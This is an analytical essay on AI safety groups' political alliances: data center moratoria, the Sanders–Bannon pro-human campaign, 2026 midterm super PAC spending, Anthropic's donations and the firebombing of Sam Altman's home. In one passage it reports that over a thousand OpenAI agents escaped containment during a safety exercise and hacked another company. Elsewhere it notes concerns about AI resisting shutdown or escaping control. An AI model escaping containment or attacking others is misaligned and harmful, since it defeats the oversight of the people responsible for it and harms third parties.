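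Water is the most awkward issue for AI safety groups. It is the most common reason for local opposition in press reports, according to Heatmap, but some AI safety advocates think the problem is greatly exaggerated. Understanding AI agrees with them, because data centers use little water compared with factories, farming or leisure. That comparison is of total use, so a large site could still cause a shortage in a dry county where it draws on the same wells as everyone else. But AI safety groups rely largely on a reputation for careful reasoning when they ask people to believe an unusual claim about extinction. If they repeat a claim about water that they think is false, they risk that reputation to gain a few votes at a planning meeting. Electricity is a safer issue to raise, because data centers use a great deal of it and utilities sometimes pass the cost of upgrades on to all their customers.

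Unions are divided, as Gage notes, because the building trades want the construction jobs. Mesa reports that critics complain data centers often employ relatively few people once built. The building trades therefore depend on a steady supply of new projects, and a long moratorium threatens them more than almost anyone else. Politicians try to keep their support by setting conditions on how companies build. The bill New York's legislature passed includes labor protections, and Hinojosa wants to require licensed union labor. A union that obtains such terms has a reason to want the halt to end. Labor also has no single position for an AI safety group to support. Brian Merchant, the labor journalist, told Understanding AI that the head of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of US unions, would probably have no clear answer about what AI policy it wants.

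National politics may also narrow the support that local campaigns have built. An organiser against the Howell project described a crowd of goths and of grandmothers with walkers, and said, "It's not political." Republicans have acted against data centers too. Abbott paused permits, and 23 Texas senators, including the Republican who chairs the finance committee, support a bill to repeal the state's tax break. The Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill, by contrast, is sponsored by two of the best-known left-wing politicians in the country. It has no Republican co-sponsor, even though Steve Bannon endorsed it. His endorsement has also made opponents of data centers easier for the industry to mock. The investor Joe Lonsdale calls them the "BBC", for Bernie, Bannon and the Chinese Communist Party, The Jerusalem Post reports.

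Partisanship can't be the whole explanation, because no Democratic senator has co-sponsored the bill either. The bill would stop data center construction in every state, including in places that want the tax revenue, while a local ban applies only in the community that adopted it. Many people who don't want a data center next door may not object to one far away, so a national moratorium would go further than they want.

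### The moratorium as bargaining power

Supporters of the alliance can accept that the delays are short and still defend it, because they see a moratorium as a way to make companies negotiate. Understanding AI suggests that a national halt, tied to later AI legislation, would give people living near data centers a break from construction and give advocates of AI safety, child welfare and labor rights some leverage. A company that fears falling four months behind its rivals might agree to outside audits to avoid that risk, even if a bill requiring the audits would never have passed on its own.

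The threat appears credible. Analysts at the investment firm TD Cowen wrote that Abbott's decision to resume permits would lead Democrats to press Hinojosa to take a firm stand, which would reduce the odds of an early deal with developers. Companies can't easily ignore governments that control 45% of the capacity they plan to build.

AI safety groups do not hold this bargaining power. It belongs to whoever decides when a moratorium ends, and they can use it on any subject they choose. Hochul's moratorium ends within a year, while the state writes rules about utility bills, the environment and payments to towns. Hinojosa's would end when Texas passes laws on such matters as subsidies, union labor and local consent. Neither has made safety testing of frontier models a condition, so companies could meet both sets of demands without conceding anything to AI safety groups. The Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez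 bill would let construction resume only after AI legislation passes, but the bill itself has almost no chance of passing. Even if it did, much would depend on which law counted as "comprehensive".

To gain from a state moratorium, an AI safety group would have to get a condition of its own into the terms for lifting it. For example, a state could refuse permits for the largest sites unless the companies that train models there accept outside audits. The audits would barely affect the sites' neighbors, who would have no strong reason to oppose the condition or to insist on it. If a developer offered them cheaper electricity in exchange for dropping the audits, the AI safety group would probably be the only one still asking for them.

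Texas is the obvious place to try a moratorium. Its legislature meets from January 12, 2027, and Hinojosa takes office a week later with the power to replace Abbott's directives. Most laws the legislature passes in the spring would not take effect until September, so a moratorium that lasted until then would run for more than seven months. Epoch expects Google's Goodnight data center, already under construction in Texas, to be one of the next record-holding sites.

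## Sanders, Bannon and the Pro-Human campaign

Bernie Sanders wrote the national moratorium bill and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, endorsed it, though the two men agree on little outside AI. Since October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the AI safety group behind the 2023 pause letter, has tried to build a "pro-human" movement on agreements like this one. It organised a public statement, a longer declaration and then a conference where both men spoke.

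### From one demand to thirty-three

The statement came out on October 22, 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which the institute defined as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Bannon signed, as did the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and several evangelical leaders. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted over 50,000 signatures and called the signers the broadest group ever to back an open letter on AI safety.

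The supporters didn't all have the same thing in mind. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". It also quotes Max Tegmark, the institute's president, as saying that experts want to ban superintelligence. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt thought that when companies talk about building superintelligence, they mean AI that imitates humans, grooms children and makes money from advertising. A law against manipulative chatbots might satisfy Gordon-Levitt without restricting the research that worries Russell. "Superintelligence" had become another of Critch's conflationary terms, even though it came with a definition.

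The declaration of March 4, 2026 was much broader. Hardin (2026) writes in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* that its supporters drafted it in several workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has 33 principles. Seven are about human control, including an off-switch for powerful systems, a rule against AI that can replicate itself or resist shutdown, and a prohibition on superintelligence with the same two conditions as before. The other 26 cover monopolies, children, privacy, legal liability and many other topics. Some are specific, such as criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. Others, such as the principle that AI development should "prioritize solving real problems", would be hard to oppose. The principles don't mention China, data centers or whether federal law should override state AI laws.

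By December 5, 2026, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed the declaration. That is far fewer than the statement's 50,000, but the institute invited only organisations and prominent individuals to sign the declaration. Its signatories include Bannon, Rice and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. The launch announcement listed Progressive Democrats of America among the endorsers, but not Sanders.

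The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the union federation, added its own statement. The institute supported "the spirit" of the principles and affirmed their five headings, then listed eight policies it wanted, including stronger bargaining rights, copyright protection and a say for workers in AI research. None of the eight concerns superintelligence. The list answers Brian Merchant's doubt that the federation could say what AI policy it wants. It also suggests that an AI safety group shouldn't count on the unions' support if the only issue is the prohibition on superintelligence.

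In a poll published with the declaration, 73% of 1,004 likely voters wanted children protected from manipulative AI, and 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. If these figures are right, AI safety groups gain little by hiding their main concern behind a more popular one. But the poll accompanied a campaign document, and agreeing with a survey question takes much less commitment than attending a planning meeting.

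The Future of Life Institute has more money for this work than most AI safety groups. It has over 35 full-time staff. In early 2026 it began an advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, with a budget of up to $8 million, many times PauseAI UK's annual running costs. The launch announcement did not include the cost of the workshops or the New Orleans meeting.

### The assembly in Washington

The institute also organised the Pro-Human Assembly, an all-day event in Washington on September 15, 2026. News reports named no other funder. The timing was good because the researcher Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic over safety, and leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed slower development the weekend before.

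Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, listed Coxon among the speakers, along with Sanders, Bannon, union leaders, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco and the actor Ashley Judd. Some had conflicting interests. Megan Garcia, the child-safety campaigner who had opposed the state-law ban, told Curi that parents would not accept a good Kids Online Safety Act in return for "a bad AI law". Senator Marsha Blackburn, who was also on the programme, had led the work on the White House's version of that trade. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, cited an agreement with Microsoft on students' data as the kind of solution emerging while Congress did nothing. That agreement may be good for schools, but it doesn't restrict frontier AI.

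Sanders, who spoke before Bannon, called AI regulation "as American as apple pie" and described Trump's ignorance of the subject as "truly embarrassing". He wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, to pause advanced AI. Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that Bannon wanted to "quarantine" American AI from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to regulation at home. Both men attacked the technology industry's "oligarchs".

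### What the two men want

Sanders mostly wants Congress to act. On September 23, he and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, presented a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), the bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, companies would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, and some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The bill defines superintelligence as any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The first part of that definition doesn't specify which humans or which abilities count, so companies could dispute it in court.

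Bannon has mainly worked through Trump. The May letter that he and other MAGA figures sent Trump asked for testing and government approval of potentially dangerous frontier models before companies deploy them. Bannon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the letter calls for the testing to be mandatory. According to Straight Arrow News' *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat*, Casar wants laws that limit concentrated power, while Bannon wants a president to use concentrated power against the industry. The division isn't absolute, since Bannon also backs the moratorium bill, which only Congress can pass, and Sanders needs a president to negotiate his treaty.

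| Subject | Sanders | Bannon | Could both sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate power | AI's future can't be left to a few "oligarchs" | Americans shouldn't be "supplicants to the oligarchs" | Yes, but this is a complaint and not yet an ask |
| Jobs | One of his reasons for the moratorium bill | Has long warned Trump's supporters about job losses | Also only a complaint |
| Superintelligence | Permanent ban | Prohibition until science and the public support lifting it | Probably the conditional version |
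| Most powerful models | Pause, then federal approval before deployment | Mandatory testing and approval before deployment | Yes, approval |
| Data centers | Wrote the moratorium bill | Endorsed it | Yes |
| State AI laws | Voted to remove the state-law ban in 2025 | Campaigned against it | Yes, against preemption |
| China | Treaty to pause advanced AI | No access to American chips or technology | No |

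Of these, federal approval before deployment looks like the most useful shared demand for an AI safety group. It applies directly to frontier models, both men have already called for it, and neither has to change his position on China to support it. But a joint text would have to settle who gives the approval. Sanders would create a department by law, while the letter Bannon signed would leave the matter to Trump. In June, when an interviewer raised Trump's interest in partial public ownership of AI companies, Sanders said he had no great confidence that Trump would do the right thing, Common Dreams reported.

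Approval before deployment could also come too late, because a company can lose control of a system before it seeks approval. In the Hugging Face attack, which Sanders cited when he announced his bill, over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked another company, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The declaration goes further and calls for independent review before companies develop highly autonomous systems that aren't obviously controllable. Bannon signed the declaration, and the pause in Sanders's bill would also apply to development, so the two may be able to make a stronger joint demand.

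Sanders's ideas about ownership fit less well. In June he proposed a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies to finance a public wealth fund. NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* reported that the fund could send every American $1,000 and would give the public half the seats on the companies' boards. The public's representatives could then block harmful decisions, as Sanders argued, but voters who received money from AI companies would also have a reason to want those companies to grow.

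### Humans First

Amy Kremer chairs Humans First, the conservative group that organised the May letter. She was a leader of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009. She later founded Women for Trump and organised the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. Her reasons overlap with those of AI safety groups. She has said that AI "could wipe us off the face of the planet", and she also objects to technology billionaires who, in her view, care only about power and money.

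The group's founders had intended it to be bipartisan. According to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming*, which retells a Washington Post report, organisers separated its left and right wings after concluding that the two sides spoke different political languages and needed different strategies. This goes further than PauseAI UK's arrangement in London, where two brands still shared one crowd. The separation lets conservatives hear about AI from other conservatives, and neither side has to listen to the other's speeches. But members have little chance to learn whether they agree on anything beyond the immediate demand.

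Humans First planned a national day of protest against data centers for July 18, 2026, with events from Alabama to Idaho. The group's two causes can be hard for outsiders to tell apart. The New Republic's *And Now, MAGA—and MTG, Even!—Have Joined the Anti–Data Center Movement* described the May letter as an appeal to slow data center construction, but the sentence it quoted from the letter was about vetting AI models. If a friendly journalist can confuse the two, a White House official could plausibly offer Kremer's supporters cheaper electricity and consider their demands met.

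In October, Humans First published a platform called "America First AI Policy", which included export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). The export controls are close to Bannon's position on China. The visa restrictions bring back immigration, one of the disagreements Bannon had set aside to work with progressives.

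### Suspicion from both directions

Some people on the right think the left is using them. In March, Jordan Schachtel's article "Built to Deceive" argued that effective altruists had infiltrated the conservative movement. Effective altruism is a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members work on AI safety. Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks, a Trump adviser, promoted the article. Sacks also called Humans First "a censorship power play dressed up in safety language". In July, the investor Marc Andreessen helped spread a claim that Humans First was really a socialist group.

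The New Republic agrees with Schachtel that a few effective altruists fostered Humans First and then handed it to conservatives, but sees this as ordinary coalition-building. That seems fair, since the founders cared about AI safety, not socialism, and Schachtel himself allowed that the conservatives' distrust of AI might be genuine. Still, the origin story gives Sacks an easy argument to use with Trump's supporters. An AI safety group that starts a conservative organisation should expect someone to write about it, and would do better to publish its own role first.

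Many on the left suspect that warnings of extinction are advertising for the AI industry, since they make its products sound immensely powerful. Coxon replied, "This is not a marketing stunt." Gil (2026), in *Trump Shrugs Off Warnings That AI Could Cause Human Extinction*, reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and estimated the danger at above 10%. The Sanders–Casar bill provides better evidence against the charge. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly endorsed it, although it includes prison sentences and would stop much of their employers' most valuable work. An executive might exaggerate a danger to impress investors, but it is hard to explain the employees' support for such a bill that way.

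Opponents of regulation use the partnership to discredit both sides. Joe Lonsdale, whose "BBC" label groups the two men with the Chinese Communist Party, said that all three "want America to lose", according to The Jerusalem Post. The label is absurd for Bannon, who wants to cut China off from American chips. It is easier to apply to Sanders, who in April brought American and Chinese researchers together to discuss the existential threat from AI. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) reports that Tegmark joked at the event about a "Bernie to Bannon coalition". It also quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who later signed the May letter with Bannon, as saying that the government must talk to China "from a position of strength". The partners can leave China out of a declaration, but they have to address it in interviews because it is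 the first objection most of their opponents raise. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN just before the assembly that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States.

### What the campaign has produced

Congress has passed none of the campaign's main demands. Cappelletti thinks the superintelligence bill is unlikely to pass, and Sanders's own side has been cautious. In August, Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates whether they supported his call for companies to stop building machines that humans cannot control. Only one answered directly. By late September, several potential candidates were publishing AI plans, and Governor Gavin Newsom had ordered California to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies. Sanders may have contributed to this change by making milder proposals look moderate,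 which is known as a radical flank effect, but the hacking incidents and Coxon's resignation happened in the same weeks and would explain it just as well.

Bannon's route has produced a little more. On June 2, two weeks after the Humans First letter became public, Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). Kremer claimed the order as a win. It is at least a step towards her demand, though the reviews are voluntary and the letter had asked for mandatory approval. The White House had been considering stronger rules before the letter arrived, so the signers can claim only part of the credit.

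Two weeks after the assembly, Trump announced an accord with leaders of AI companies. It included internal and external reviews of their technology, but Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) makes clear that the companies will police themselves. The declaration had asked for oversight with authority to prohibit a system, "not industry self-regulation". Trump's personal views are a serious problem for anyone relying on his cooperation. When a reporter asked in September whether he shared the researchers' concerns about AI, he answered, "No, I don't have any", and said that losing to China worried him more.

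The clearest state-level result concerns children. In March, Governor Ron DeSantis told Florida's agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute on training for crisis counselors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. The institute gained a working relationship with a prominent Republican, but the project doesn't slow frontier AI development.

On November 5, two days after the midterm elections, the institute's head of US policy published "The pro-human movement is winning" in *Statement* (Kleinman, 2026). There has been little sign of joint activity since then. Sanders and Bannon have not announced a joint bill, and the latest plans from each side, the superintelligence ban and the Humans First platform, predate the election. Bills that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 lapse, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs. The new Democratic majority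 in the House could give it a hearing, but it would still need to pass the Senate and, without a two-thirds vote in both chambers, get Trump's signature.

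## Company and union money in the 2026 midterm elections

Sanders and Bannon helped AI safety groups reach an audience. Other partners, including teachers' unions, Democratic donors and Anthropic, supplied money in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026. Anthropic builds the kind of AI that many AI safety groups want to slow down.

### Who paid for what

Most of the money went through super PACs, which are political committees that can raise unlimited money from individuals, companies and unions and spend it on advertisements for or against candidates. They can't give money to candidates or plan their advertising with them. Super PACs have to name their donors, but when a donor is a nonprofit, the public may never learn who funded the nonprofit.

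Leading the Future, the first big AI network, launched in August 2025. Gage lists its main donors as the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who gave another $25 million. The network wants light regulation and one federal law that overrides state laws. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces its method to Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to punish candidates who favoured regulation and reward allies in both parties. Much of such a fund's power comes from the threat of spending, since a legislator who fears a multimillion-dollar attack may drop a bill before the fund spends anything.

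Two camps opposed it. Public First, part of the AI safety camp, started a few months later and has one super PAC for Democrats and one for Republicans. Anthropic gave Public First's parent nonprofit, Public First Action, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) lists the nonprofit's priorities, including more public information about AI companies, export controls on AI chips, and no preemption without a strong federal standard.

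The AI populists had two groups. Guardrails Alliance draws on employees of AI companies, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, leads Tomorrow Together with Karthik Ganapathy. Gage calls this camp "the punish lane" because it mostly attacks candidates it considers too close to the AI industry. The camp wants to make the industry's money politically damaging for candidates to take, and to make Democrats the party that stands up to AI companies.

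The two camps had a common opponent, but they don't seem to have agreed on a joint platform or divided the races between them. People worried about catastrophe and a company with products to sell formed a closer alliance inside Public First.

### The Bores primary

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI law. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. By Sledge's slightly lower count, spending on Bores made up 42% of the two networks' primary spending.

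Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Public First lost the race it had spent the most on, but Leading the Future had spent $8 million to defeat one supporter of AI safety, and another won. Defeating the author of an AI law may still have been worth the money if Leading the Future aimed to frighten legislators in other states. However, by spending $15 million, Public First showed those legislators that someone would defend them.

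Leading the Future was more cautious after that. It spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million left. Shortly before the vote, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Observers told Sledge that the industry had realised how much the public disliked it. Public First's money may also have discouraged Leading the Future, but the spending records don't show how much either factor mattered.

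### The results in November

Gage's post-election guide covers the races that matter most here.

| Group | Candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, supporting Democrats | Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania), Scott Wiener (California) | All four won |
| Public First, supporting Republicans | Pete Ricketts (Nebraska, Senate), Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida) | Only Ricketts won |
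| Tomorrow Together, attacking | Husted (Ohio, Senate), Marshall (Kansas, Senate), Ciscomani, Barrett, Van Orden, Bresnahan | All six lost |
| Guardrails Alliance, attacking | Husted, Aaron Flint (Montana), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina), Jay Feely (Arizona), Jimmy Gomez (California) | All five lost |
| Leading the Future, supporting in competitive races | Darline Graham (South Carolina, Senate), Flint, Buckhout | All three lost |

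The populists' eleven targets were ten people, because both groups attacked Husted. All of them were Republicans except Gomez.

For AI safety groups, the most valuable winner is probably Wiener, who wrote SB 1047. He will take the San Francisco seat of Nancy Pelosi, who helped to defeat that bill, though the seat was safely Democratic. Ricketts, the only Republican to win with Public First's support, also had help from Fairshake. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White 2026) reports that Fairshake spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent. In Florida, Leading the Future supported the Democrat Jared Moskowitz, who beat Singer, the Republican whom Public First supported.

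### Whether the money changed the results

Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026) cites an NBC projection that they would hold at least 258 of the 435 seats. In a year like that, a group that attacks Republicans will look powerful whether or not its attacks affect the results.

Among the 19 candidates whom Public First supported or the populists attacked, party predicted the winners slightly better than the AI groups' support or opposition did. Predicting that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose gets 17 of the 19 right, missing only Ricketts and Gomez. Predicting that Public First's candidates would win and the populists' targets would lose gets 15 right. The two predictions agree in most races, so the money might still have shifted some races by a point or two, but the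 results can be explained without it.

The populists' perfect record is also less surprising than it seems. If each of their ten targets already had a 90% chance of losing, and the races were independent, there would be about a one-in-three chance that all ten lost. In a national wave the results are correlated, which makes ten losses more likely. White shows how much a win rate depends on the choice of races. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The best evidence for the populists is the defeat of Gomez, a Democrat, in a very good year for Democrats, although many things besides AI can decide a single House race.

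The issue of AI and data centers probably mattered more than the super PACs. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline" and won, although Leading the Future's super PACs had spent $4.8 million supporting Graham. On the same day, voters decided against data centers in almost every local ballot measure about them.

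The exit poll combined AI and data centers in a single answer, so it grouped voters angry about their electricity bills with voters who feared losing control of AI. The result therefore doesn't show that voters had accepted the argument that AI could cause human extinction. Candidates also had good reason to talk about electricity bills.

### Whether AI safety now looks partisan

Public First believes that both parties have to take up AI safety, while the populists want it to be a Democratic issue. These aims didn't conflict in any race, since the populists attacked none of the Republicans whom Public First supported, but Republicans in Congress may not distinguish between the two camps. Transformer's campaign finance tracker labels both "pro-safety". *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports that, as of late October, AI-skeptic groups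 had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. Guardrails Alliance tried to look even-handed, and *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported that it was targeting members of both parties, but only one of its five eventual targets was a Democrat.

The parties were already moving apart. Newsweek scored every member of Congress from one (skeptic) to five (booster), and on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. The industry also favored Republicans, spending $18.5 million to support them and $11 million to support Democrats. AI safety groups didn't create this division. Public First tried to bridge it, but only one of the five Republicans it backed won. Republicans considering a vote for an AI safety bill now know that Public First's support didn't save the other four, though it would be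 unfair to blame the issue for those defeats, since Republicans who opposed regulation lost too.

Democrats can't pass an AI law alone while Trump is president. They will fall short of 60 votes in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House, so even with 258 seats they would need 32 Republicans.

Some Republicans want to compete with Democrats on AI safety instead of abandoning the issue. Two days after the election, Trump's former press secretary wrote that his party had lost ground on AI safety and should put Trump's accord with AI companies into law to win the issue by 2028 (Spicer (2026), in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*). That accord lets companies police themselves, so a law that only copied it would give AI safety groups little. But it would be a starting point for negotiation, and a party that had written off AI safety as a Democratic cause wouldn't propose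 it.

### The case for taking Anthropic's money

The main argument for company money is its scale. Leading the Future started with roughly $100 million, which protest groups such as PauseAI UK could never match. With Public First's spending included, the safety and populist super PACs outspent the industry's by $44.4 million to $27.9 million, according to the tracker that Gage uses. Legislators who might otherwise have faced only threats from the industry's super PACs could now expect help from those opposing them.

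Anthropic also asks for much of what AI safety groups want. In its July announcement, Anthropic (2026) argued that transparency was no longer enough. It said developers should have to test models that pose catastrophic risks and submit them to independent evaluation, and governments should be able to slow or block the deployment of the most dangerous ones. When a leading developer says it could accept such rules, its competitors find it harder to argue that the rules would ruin the industry. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson described the broader strategy as a "race to the top", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and pushes its rivals to compete on safety.

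Public First also did not depend entirely on one donor. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that it had raised more than $80 million by June 30, including $20 million from Anthropic. After the July gift, Anthropic's share was at most 40%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and some of its researchers gave separately to Public First's super PACs, so the share connected to Anthropic is higher than the company's own.

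The company says that neither donation can be used to influence elections. But $40 million for policy work lets the nonprofit spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns, which weakens the condition in practice. The public may also not notice the condition. Bloomberg Government described the February gift as money for candidates in its headline, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

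Anthropic resembles Yandle's bootleggers more than most of the partners in earlier cases do, because it has an interest in the details of the rules. Testing requirements cost less for a developer that already tests its models, and chip export controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Either policy could still be a good one. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI largely because they thought it wasn't taking safety seriously enough, so the company may be both Baptist and bootlegger. The warning sign would be a gap between the policies the company supports and those that would reduce the danger. Anthropic's July proposals would let a government block a model's deployment, but they don't include a halt to its development.

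There is little public evidence that the money made Public First's allies softer on the industry. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which is connected to Public First, ran the advertisements against the Obernolte–Trahan preemption draft. The policy writer Anton Leicht criticises that campaign for ignoring the draft's safety rules and linking preemption to murders and school shootings. On this evidence, AI safety groups that enter electoral politics may be more likely to adopt campaigners' habits than their corporate donors' views.

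### The break in November

The strain became public within two weeks of the vote. On November 14, an adviser to Guardrails Alliance who had managed Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York posted advice to the AI safety community on LessWrong. The adviser argues in *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026) that any rule strong enough to reduce extinction risk, such as a pause or a ban on superintelligence, would also reduce the companies' profits, so AI safety groups should not expect OpenAI or Anthropic to be an ally "when substantial checks on their power are on the table".

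The premise is sound, but the conclusion doesn't always follow. A company can support a costly rule if its rivals bear the same cost or a larger one, as eastern coal producers did when they backed scrubbers. Leaders of both companies had endorsed slower development in September. The argument is more convincing for a permanent ban on superintelligence, which would take away much of what investors in these companies are paying for. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, so it now has many more investors who would object.

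themayadecline offers the populist left as a better partner, but on terms that go well beyond a temporary alliance. The post expects a struggle lasting decades, and treats laws against denying people health benefits, replacing workers without compensation and putting chatbots in schools as part of the same fight. An AI safety group that accepted all this would have a reliable opponent of the companies on its side and a much longer list of demands to support.

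On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that such AI could escape human control. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the organisers' charges that Anthropic presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, in February dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

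The signers included the heads of the Future of Life Institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI, all of which want to stop or pause the development of superintelligence. The head of the Authors Guild and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement, which wants AI built as fast as possible. Another signer, Tim Estes, chairs Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI group that had just spent about $2 million supporting Republican Senate candidates. Dan Hendrycks, the Center for AI Safety's director, said, "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything."

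The statement's claim that Anthropic "lobbied for self-serving regulation" shows how safety researchers and accelerationists could sign the same text. A safety researcher can take it to mean that the company weakened bills that would have restrained it. An accelerationist, who would prefer no bill at all, can take it to mean that Anthropic wanted regulation to shut out competitors. These complaints are nearly opposite, so the phrase works like one of Critch's conflationary terms.

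The statement urges people to "reject" Anthropic's attempt to gain power. It also doesn't name a law, a regulator or anything the company should do. That made it easy to sign, and *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 signatures within a week. But the signers have no next step that they would all support. More than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on November 19 made a more specific demand. They wanted a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously, which Verdon would presumably oppose.

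Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision of systems "that put safety and humans at the center". The statement didn't stop the company from raising more than $81 billion in its share sale, a record, but it may have done more to make the public see Anthropic as separate from the AI safety movement. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". That separation could help campaigners whom critics accuse of advertising for the industry, but it makes it harder for Public First to explain why it accepted $40 million from a company that much of its own movement calls unsafe.

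Refusing such money in future would mean giving up large sums. Anthropic's two gifts nearly equaled the total that the safety and populist super PACs spent on candidates in 2026, and Leading the Future is keeping its remaining $20 million for a campaign that it says will continue through 2028.

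## The attack on Sam Altman's home and the speed of public opinion

Public First has to defend its choice to take Anthropic's money, but critics can also blame an AI safety group for people it never chose to work with. In April 2026, a man who had written about human extinction allegedly tried to kill Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Journalists soon found that the man had posted in PauseAI's online forum.

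### What happened on April 10, 2026

Prosecutors allege that a 20-year-old from a Houston suburb threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco at about four in the morning. It set fire to an outside gate. Less than an hour later, at OpenAI's headquarters three miles away, he allegedly hit the glass doors with a chair and told guards he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt.

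According to the US Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), police found kerosene, a lighter and a document titled "Your Last Warning". The document advocated killing the heads of AI companies and their investors, and listed names and addresses. Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reported that it also discussed "our impending extinction".

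The man faces federal charges and state charges that include attempted murder. In July a judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19. His lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). If the lawyer is right, illness may explain more of the attack than any argument about AI does.

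Other incidents that week had no known link to him. Police arrested two people for shooting at Altman's house within 48 hours of the fire, then released them while the investigation continued. Three days before the fire, someone had shot at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city council member who supported a data center in his district. Gibson found a note reading "No data centers" under the doormat. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that a Princeton research group had recorded at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centers. An AI safety group that works with data center opponents therefore has to consider violence by their supporters as well as its own.

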